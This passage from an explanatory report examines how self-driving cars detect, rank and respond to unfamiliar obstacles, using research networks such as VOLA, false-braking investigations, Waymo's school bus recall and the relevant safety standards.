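This grid still partly depends on classes because its inputs come from an ordinary detection and tracking system, so an object that the detector misses won't appear in it. *UnO* (2024) describes a network that avoids this by learning to forecast occupied space directly from unlabelled lidar scans. Its training doesn't require a list of classes or annotators to draw a box around every rare object. The network predicted future lidar scans better than earlier methods on three driving datasets, which is a good result for geometry in general but not a direct test on unfamiliar objects.

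Many occupancy networks also assign a class to whatever fills each cell, so they again depend on a list of classes. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) reports that they tend to force unfamiliar objects into known classes. This error does less harm if the chosen class still counts as an obstacle. If a network labels a fallen mattress "trailer", the grid still contains an obstacle to avoid, but the label "road" would remove it.

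In *VOLA*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to mark where a car can drive in camera images, then tested them on kinds of object absent from the training images, such as horses and excavators. All five correctly marked about 98 to 99 percent of these objects' pixels as places not to drive. A network could score perfectly on this test by marking everything as blocked, but on ordinary street scenes their maps overlapped with the correct ones by 68 to 84 percent. Recognising that something is in the way seems to be much easier than recognising what it is.

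A planner that accounts for moving objects also needs the occupied cells grouped into objects. Mohan, Hindel and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning*, first flag the parts of a lidar scan where the network's uncertainty is unusually high, then group those parts by their features into separate unknown objects. The method outperformed earlier ones on two datasets. But it sets its threshold relative to the scan's average uncertainty, so it may flag parts of a scene that contains nothing unfamiliar.

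### Thin chains, steam and closed lanes

A car that avoids every occupied cell still has to detect which cells are occupied. Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically. At 50 metres, neighbouring beams are about 17 cm apart, so a chain 2 cm thick can hang between them and a plank 10 cm high may reflect only one beam or none. At 20 metres the gap is still 7 cm, and a car travelling at 45 mph would have almost no room left to stop.

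This may help explain the 16 collisions between Waymo's cars and chains or gates. But The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA described several of the incidents it investigated as collisions with "clearly visible objects", so sensor limits probably don't explain them all. Waymo reported that a software release in November 2024 made such collisions significantly less likely. The last one it listed happened on December 11, about two weeks before the release had reached every car.

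Other drivers' behaviour can reveal an obstacle that a car's own sensors miss. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a rule for a driving simulator under which a lane is probably blocked if several cars change lanes near the same spot, away from any junction. The rule doesn't require identifying the obstacle, but it can't help the first car that reaches it.

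Steam and litter cause the opposite problem. Lidar reflects off steam from a manhole and off a drifting plastic bag, so both can mark cells in the grid as occupied. A system that uses only occupancy data has no basis for driving through them. To avoid stopping for every bag, it needs some estimate of what the car would hit.

Free space is not always safe to enter. The gaps between the cones on a closed freeway lane are physically empty, and Waymo recalled its cars partly because they drove into construction zones at speed.

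### Predicting consequences instead of names

Zhang and colleagues argue that flagging an object as "unknown" gives a car too little to act on, since a deer and a mattress may both be unknown but only the deer can be hurt. Listing how bad it would be to hit every rare object isn't realistic either. Their network, VOLA, ranks every pixel on two scales instead of naming the object.

One scale, drivability, has seven ranks, from 6 for the car's own lane down to 0 for places where it can't drive. Ranks in between cover lanes it may legally move into, lanes blocked by a red light, off-road space for emergencies and oncoming lanes. The other scale, vulnerability, measures how bad contact would be:

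- **4:** people and animals without protection, including cyclists
- **3:** cars, trucks and buses
- **2:** heavy structures such as walls
- **1:** light obstacles and roadside structures
- **0:** nothing to hit

VOLA starts from Qwen3.5, a model trained on large amounts of text and images. It takes the model's internal features for each 32-by-32-pixel patch, before the model writes any text. A smaller network combines these features with fine detail from the original picture to give every pixel a rank. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 3,752 frames from the CARLA driving simulator, where software could generate the correct ranks automatically.

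They compared it with four conventional networks trained on the same ranks, and with six other systems given only a written description of each rank. The figures below show the percentage of pixels on unfamiliar objects that got the correct vulnerability rank.

| | Best conventional network | Best prompted system | VOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, average over ranks | 57.1 | 53.9 | 69.4 |
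| Simulated scenes, average over ranks | 58.7 | 54.6 | 67.2 |
| People and animals, real photographs | 69.6 | – | 77.5 |
| People and animals, simulated scenes | 48.1 | – | 54.9 |
| Light obstacles, real photographs | 25.8 | – | 38.3 |

VOLA clearly does better on unfamiliar objects, but its advantage almost disappears on familiar ones. On ordinary street photographs, two of the conventional networks were slightly better at judging vulnerability. VOLA also missed 45 percent of the pixels on unfamiliar people and animals in the simulated scenes. The figures are calculated per pixel, so a car might still recognise a horse from the pixels it ranked correctly, but they don't measure how often it would.

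The vulnerability scale works well for a woman pushing a bicycle because pedestrians and cyclists share a rank, so a network that switches between the two labels still outputs the same rank. But the ranks are also a short category scheme, and they can produce new in-between cases. A wheelchair, for example, counts as a light obstacle when empty and as a vulnerable person when occupied. Neither scale covers whether an object can move, so even a perfect VOLA map would not have predicted that Elaine Herzberg would cross. VOLA also isn't connected to any software that plans a route or applies the brakes.

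After its software gave a utility pole too low a damage score, Waymo updated the software and added hard road edges to its map around poles of this kind. These edges keep the car away even if the score is wrong again, but only where the map includes them.

### A second system that can brake

Zoox's robotaxis have an extra layer of software that uses its own perception and algorithms to check whether the main system's planned path is safe and to intervene if it isn't, according to the company's safety case (Zoox, 2026). A Zoox job advertisement, *Machine Learning Engineer*, describes a collision avoidance system that runs in parallel with the main one and combines geometric algorithms with deep learning. The geometric part could in principle respond to anything solid in the car's path, but the learned part depends on its training examples, so it may share some of the main system's gaps.

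A second layer helps most when it fails on different objects from the first. If two systems each miss 1 percent of obstacles and their errors are independent, both will miss the same obstacle 0.01 percent of the time. If both were trained on the same labelled data, that figure could be close to 1 percent.

Ordinary cars have had separate emergency braking for years, and US law will eventually require it. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* defines such a system as one that detects imminent collisions with "vehicles, objects, and road users", but its performance tests only require the car to avoid a vehicle ahead in its lane and a dummy of an adult or child pedestrian. The standard has no test with a cyclist, an animal or a mattress, so a manufacturer could meet it with a system that recognises only vehicles and pedestrians. The pedestrian requirement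 applies only up to 73 km/h (about 45 mph), roughly the speed of Uber's car before the crash.

NHTSA estimated in 2024 that its automatic emergency braking rule would prevent 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries, at a cost of about $354 million a year. On November 24, 2026, the agency proposed delaying the deadline for major carmakers from 2029 to 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on unnecessary braking.

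### The price of false alarms

Unnecessary braking is the main argument against a system that stops for anything. NHTSA has investigated Honda's emergency brakes, which drivers said activated with nothing in the way. By April 2024, the agency had 2,876 complaints in an investigation covering around 3 million vehicles (Carrier Management, 2024). NHTSA linked 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents to the possible defect. A second investigation, described in NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), covered 295,125 other Hondas and 475 reports, three of which alleged a crash.

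That is about one report per 1,000 vehicles in the first investigation and 1.6 in the second, over several years of driving. The true rate could be higher, because many drivers never complain, or lower, because some of the braking may have been justified. Honda suggested that some customers had misunderstood the system. Many of those customers told NHTSA that dealers either couldn't reproduce the problem or called it normal.

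Zoox's test vehicles had a similar problem on a much smaller scale. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that hard braking by the company's software contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. According to Zoox, a car in Las Vegas braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle speeding up to overtake hit the car from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the car.

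All four collisions involved vulnerable road users. A needless stop moves the risk from someone in front of the car to someone behind it, who may be on a motorcycle, so braking is not always the cautious choice.

A braking system can wait for several detections before it acts. Suppose it checks for obstacles ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. If it braked at every alarm, it would brake unnecessarily 36 times an hour. If it needed three alarms in a row and its errors were independent, it would brake unnecessarily about once in 28,000 hours. The two extra checks take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels 4 metres. Uber's car travelled about five times as far during its one-second delay. Real errors are rarely independent, though. Steam stays in place for many frames, so waiting for a third alarm would do little to prevent braking for it.

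The US standard limits false braking in only a few set situations, so a system that brakes for steam or litter could still pass. One of its false-alarm tests uses a 25 mm thick steel plate like those that cover roadworks. The car fails if, in response to the plate, it adds 0.25 g or more to the braking the driver is already applying.

### Why forecasts still need a class

A person waiting at the kerb and a post beside them both have a recorded speed of zero and identical tracking histories. The car therefore needs some information about what they are to predict which one might step into the road. Mahjourian and colleagues kept separate forecasts for vehicles and pedestrians because the two behave so differently.

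An object's class should be able to add possible movements to the car's forecasts, but never remove the forecast in which the object keeps its measured speed and direction. Classing the object as a pedestrian would add the possibility that it steps off the kerb, and classing it as a vehicle would add the possibility that it turns at the junction. In Tempe, the label "bicycle" would have added a path along the lane but kept the path across it. The drawback is a longer list of possible paths, more of which will cross the car's own.

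Default actions need the same care. Stopping can cause a rear-end collision, and pulling over can be worse. While pulling over, Cruise's car dragged a woman and Waymo's car hit the utility pole. Even after a safe stop, a car should move again only if it has a reason to. Zoox found that its stationary cars could lose track of someone lying beside them and then drive off. Its separate system for detecting impacts alerts remote staff, but it can't detect a person who fell without touching the car.

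### What to do with "other"

A design that uses classes needs a rule for its residual class. Ignoring these objects, treating them as stationary, and treating them as the most vulnerable thing they could plausibly be lead to very different results:

| Object labelled "other" | Ignored | Treated as stationary | Treated as the most vulnerable plausible class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag drifting across the lane | Car drives on harmlessly | Car may brake once the bag is in its path | Car brakes early and may be hit from behind |
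| Mattress in the lane | Car hits it | Car stops or steers around it | Car stops or steers around it |
| Trash bin at the kerb | Car drives on harmlessly | Car drives on harmlessly | Car slows for nothing |
| Person crossing in a bulky costume | Car hits the person | Car brakes late | Car brakes early |

Ignoring an unidentified object is defensible only when the software has good evidence that hitting it would be harmless. Treating the object as stationary works for mattresses and bins, which may be why the rule seemed reasonable to Uber, but it disregards the motion of moving objects. Cruise chose the most cautious treatment for unidentified obstacles in the road.

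The word "plausible" keeps the cautious rule from stopping traffic. An object 20 cm high isn't a standing adult, and one travelling at 60 mph isn't a pedestrian. For objects that could be people, the choice depends on how bad a needless stop is compared with hitting a person. Suppose one in 50 unidentified, person-sized objects beside the road is a person, who has a 60 percent chance of stepping out. If each stop carries a penalty of 5, braking for all 50 objects gives a total penalty of 250. Driving past them all gives an expected penalty of 60 if hitting a person counts as 100, and 600 if it counts as 1,000. A company that values a life highly enough should therefore accept 49 needless stops, or at least have the car slow down for all 50 objects.

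These rules apply only to objects that the classifier labels "other". *ProOOD* (2026) reports that occupancy networks tend to assign unfamiliar objects to rare known classes. A car that follows the rules could therefore still drive into an unfamiliar object that it has labeled "trailer". Rare classes need some of the same precautions, including a forecast based on the object's measured motion.

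## Changing the categories after deployment

Designers have to choose rules for "other" and for rare classes before they know which objects will cause trouble. Once the system is in use, they can find some of the cases they missed in its records and change the classes or how the system responds to each class.

### Finding the gaps

A company can log every input labeled "other", every object whose label kept changing, and every decision that a person later reversed. For example, a remote assistant might correct a car, a moderator might restore a removed post after an appeal, or a doctor might move a patient up a triage level. Reviewers then look for similar cases, because fifty awkwardly towed pickups under "other" may justify a new class in a way that fifty unrelated objects don't.

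Random checks alone would seldom find such cases. Suppose a gap affects one decision in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 decisions has about a 10 percent chance of including an affected one. If the logs hold 1 percent of all decisions but half of the affected ones, a random sample of 10,000 logged decisions would include about five affected ones.

The other half never reach the logs, because the classifier gave them a steady, confident label and nobody objected. To find those, the company has to monitor outcomes such as near misses and broken traffic rules. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a safety argument that depends on responding to near misses before a similar case causes a loss. Koopman and colleagues warn that the argument would also have to cover rare cases that occur together. This happened when San Francisco's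 traffic signals went dark.

### What each repair costs

| Repair | Example | Relabelling | Retraining | Comparison with old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split a class | "Bus" becomes "school bus" and "other bus" | All old examples of that class | Yes | Adding the new classes together restores the old total |
| Add a class | "Person pushing a bicycle" | Old examples of every class it draws from | Yes | Totals for several old classes shift |
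| Allow overlap | A bus can also be a traffic signal | Any example that may need a second label | Yes, with yes-or-no outputs | Labels no longer add up to the number of objects |
| Change the response | Stay still for any extended stop arm | None | None, if the response is a written rule | Labels stay comparable, but outcomes before and after do not |

Relabelling can take months, as Embacher and colleagues' search for rare objects did.

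A company can keep old figures usable by labeling one sample under both schemes. Suppose it used to record 10,000 pedestrians and 5,000 cyclists a month, and the sample shows that 3 percent of the pedestrians and 8 percent of the cyclists belong in a new class for people pushing bicycles. Under the new scheme, each old month would have had about 700 people pushing bicycles, 9,700 pedestrians and 4,600 cyclists. Without this correction, cycling would seem to fall by 8 percent in the month the scheme changed.

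Retraining can also change how the classifier handles everything else, so the company has to repeat its tests. Koopman and colleagues point out that engineers who fix bugs until a system passes its tests have removed only the bugs those tests can find.

### A bus that is also a stop signal

A school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out is both a vehicle and a traffic signal. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, defines traffic control devices to include signs and signals mounted on school buses.

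In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because cars stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on too early. Waymo had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

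By Waymo's account, the failure came from a conflict between the bus's two roles, not from misclassification. A driver should wait for the signal but make way for the vehicle, and the software made way when it should have waited. Waymo mainly fixed this by changing the software's response so that waiting for the signal took priority. This explanation comes from Waymo's description of the defect, because the company left the form's separate entry for the cause blank.

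Ignoring the bus's class would not have helped, because a car that treated the bus as an ordinary obstacle would have driven around it. If Waymo's account is complete, the recall therefore does not meet the fourth condition for calling category-crossing a cause.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks the account is incomplete. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he writes that in many of the videos the car never visibly slowed or stopped. Those cars might have failed to detect the bus or its signals, which would be a different fault.

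The logs described above could easily have failed to show the fault behind the recall, because the software may have labelled the bus correctly throughout. Waymo found the fault by monitoring outcomes. It traced the first known event to September 22, and in October its engineers investigated why its cars were passing stopped school buses more often. A committee approved an urgent fix on October 30, and the company installed it on every affected car between November 5 and 17. Koopman argues that Waymo acted only under public pressure. The dates don't show whether this is true, because NHTSA opened its own investigation on October 17, after a news report about one of the cars.

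### Violations after the fix

The Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of the November violations may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but one on January 12 happened eight weeks after Waymo finished installing it.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of that incident. The empty car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

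The car correctly stopped and asked, but the human assistant gave the wrong answer. The question also combined two judgements, so "No" could have meant that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. A classifier trained on such answers would learn the assistant's mistakes, so logs of human corrections need checking too.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, and that the agency has not yet determined why. It is therefore unknown whether classification played a part in the later violations, except for the January incident.

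The fix may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, while the later incidents could span most of a year. If there were 12 incidents in the first two months and 20 in the next ten, most would have happened after the fix even though the monthly rate fell by two thirds. NHTSA has kept the actual total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, though schools were closed for part of that time.

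Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman disputes this, dividing Austin's 24 violations by a fleet of about 200 cars to get 12 percent, compared with roughly 1 percent for human drivers. But a robotaxi probably encounters far more school buses than a private car, so checking either claim requires the number of violations per stopped bus. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered one.

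Koopman wanted Waymo to exclude stopped school buses from its cars' operating conditions until the company could show that the cars handled them safely. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., School Transportation News reports, but the company refused. Waymo did accept tighter weather limits to address flooded roads while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA's recall notice.

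Koopman also suggested a milder rule, under which a car would treat every stopped school bus as loading children, whatever its lights were doing. The car would still have to recognise the school bus, but would no longer have to interpret its signals. It would sometimes wait behind a parked, empty bus.

### What standards and laws require

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as those caused by a classifier that can't handle a scene. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A company has to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until it can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also has to keep monitoring its vehicles after release. The school bus fault would have been an unknown hazardous scenario until the autumn of 2025, when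 it became a known one.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a company to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The company must also track measurements that could show the assumptions in its safety case are wrong. For a robotaxi, one such measurement could be how often it passes a school bus with the stop arm out.

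Koopman is the standard's primary author, as he told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), but he has questioned the usual definition of a safety case. In a slide presentation, Koopman (2024) pointed out that this definition assumes a given environment, while cars meet obstacles and vehicle types that nobody expected. His examples included collisions with an articulated bus and a utility pole.

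Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer asked Congress to make safety cases compulsory (Peña, 2026, *Written Testimony*). Peña also reported that an outside auditor had approved the company's safety case programme after assessing it against industry best practices and a different ISO standard.

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules are binding and take effect in January 2027. Manufacturers must have audited safety processes, provide structured evidence that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report on performance in service, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*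 (2026).

The United States, China and the European Union all endorsed the global technical regulation for automated driving systems, but it binds manufacturers only after a country writes it into its own law. China is drafting mandatory standards that build on it and add more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

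### Too many rare cases to fix

Monitoring and repair work well if a few problems cause most of the risk. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, used two examples to show how they could fail. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles:

- There are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, engineers see each kind about ten times and can fix practically all of them.
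- There are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles. In a billion miles, engineers see only about 1 percent of them. After they fix those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

More generally, suppose surprise $i$ occurs at random $r_i$ times per mile, and engineers fix it permanently the first time they see it. After $T$ miles, the expected rate of surprises is

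$$R(T) = \sum_i r_i e^{-r_i T}.$$

If each kind of list accounts for half the risk, the first billion miles raise the distance between surprises from 1 million to 2.02 million miles, but the second billion raise it only to 2.04 million. Early progress can therefore be a poor guide to later progress.

Real surprises may well be this varied. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a damp road, which falls between the wet and dry roads in a car's training data. Other surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian who may want to cross, but a worker holding a stop sign on a pole is directing traffic, and the car must wait until the worker turns the sign. A hundred ordinary things can form 161,700 different groups of three, which is too many to test, even though most are harmless.

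The arithmetic also holds only if every fix works and updates add no new faults. The school bus recall shows that an update can add a fault, and the later violations suggest that not every fix works. Koopman suspects that systems trained as a single network, from sensor data to driving, are especially hard to correct with more examples, though he calls this speculation.

However, Koopman assumes that each fix covers only one kind of surprise. A new class for towed pickups would fit that assumption, but a rule to brake for any solid object in the car's path would cover thousands of kinds. Koopman himself concluded in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that cars need to handle novelty well and detect when they have encountered something unexpected. Remote assistants now do part of that work, but only if the car requests help in time and the person answers correctly.

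### Fleet crash data

Developers can reply that the total risk is already low, however many rare cases remain. Peña told the Senate that Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. They had a tenth as many crashes causing serious or worse injuries, and a twelfth as many injuring pedestrians, as human drivers covering the same distance in similar conditions. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo estimated that its cars reduced property damage claims by 88 percent and bodily injury claims by 92 percent over their first 25 million miles.

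Low crash totals are good evidence against inferring from Koopman's argument that robotaxis must be more dangerous than human drivers, because the totals include rare cases, whether or not anyone has listed them. In his second example, a fleet would meet about 200 surprises in 200 million miles, and if many of them caused serious injuries, those injuries would appear in the totals. But his argument is about how much further the risk will fall as engineers fix one case after another, and a low total doesn't show that the risk will keep falling.

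The figures come from Waymo and combine many versions of its software. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every update may invalidate earlier experience and that crash rates for human drivers are hard to pin down. Two hundred million miles is also too few to compare deaths reliably, because US traffic deaths average only a little more than one per 100 million miles.

Crash totals are even less useful for judging a repair to one part of a scheme. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault, so the violations that led to the recall added no crashes to its safety figures.
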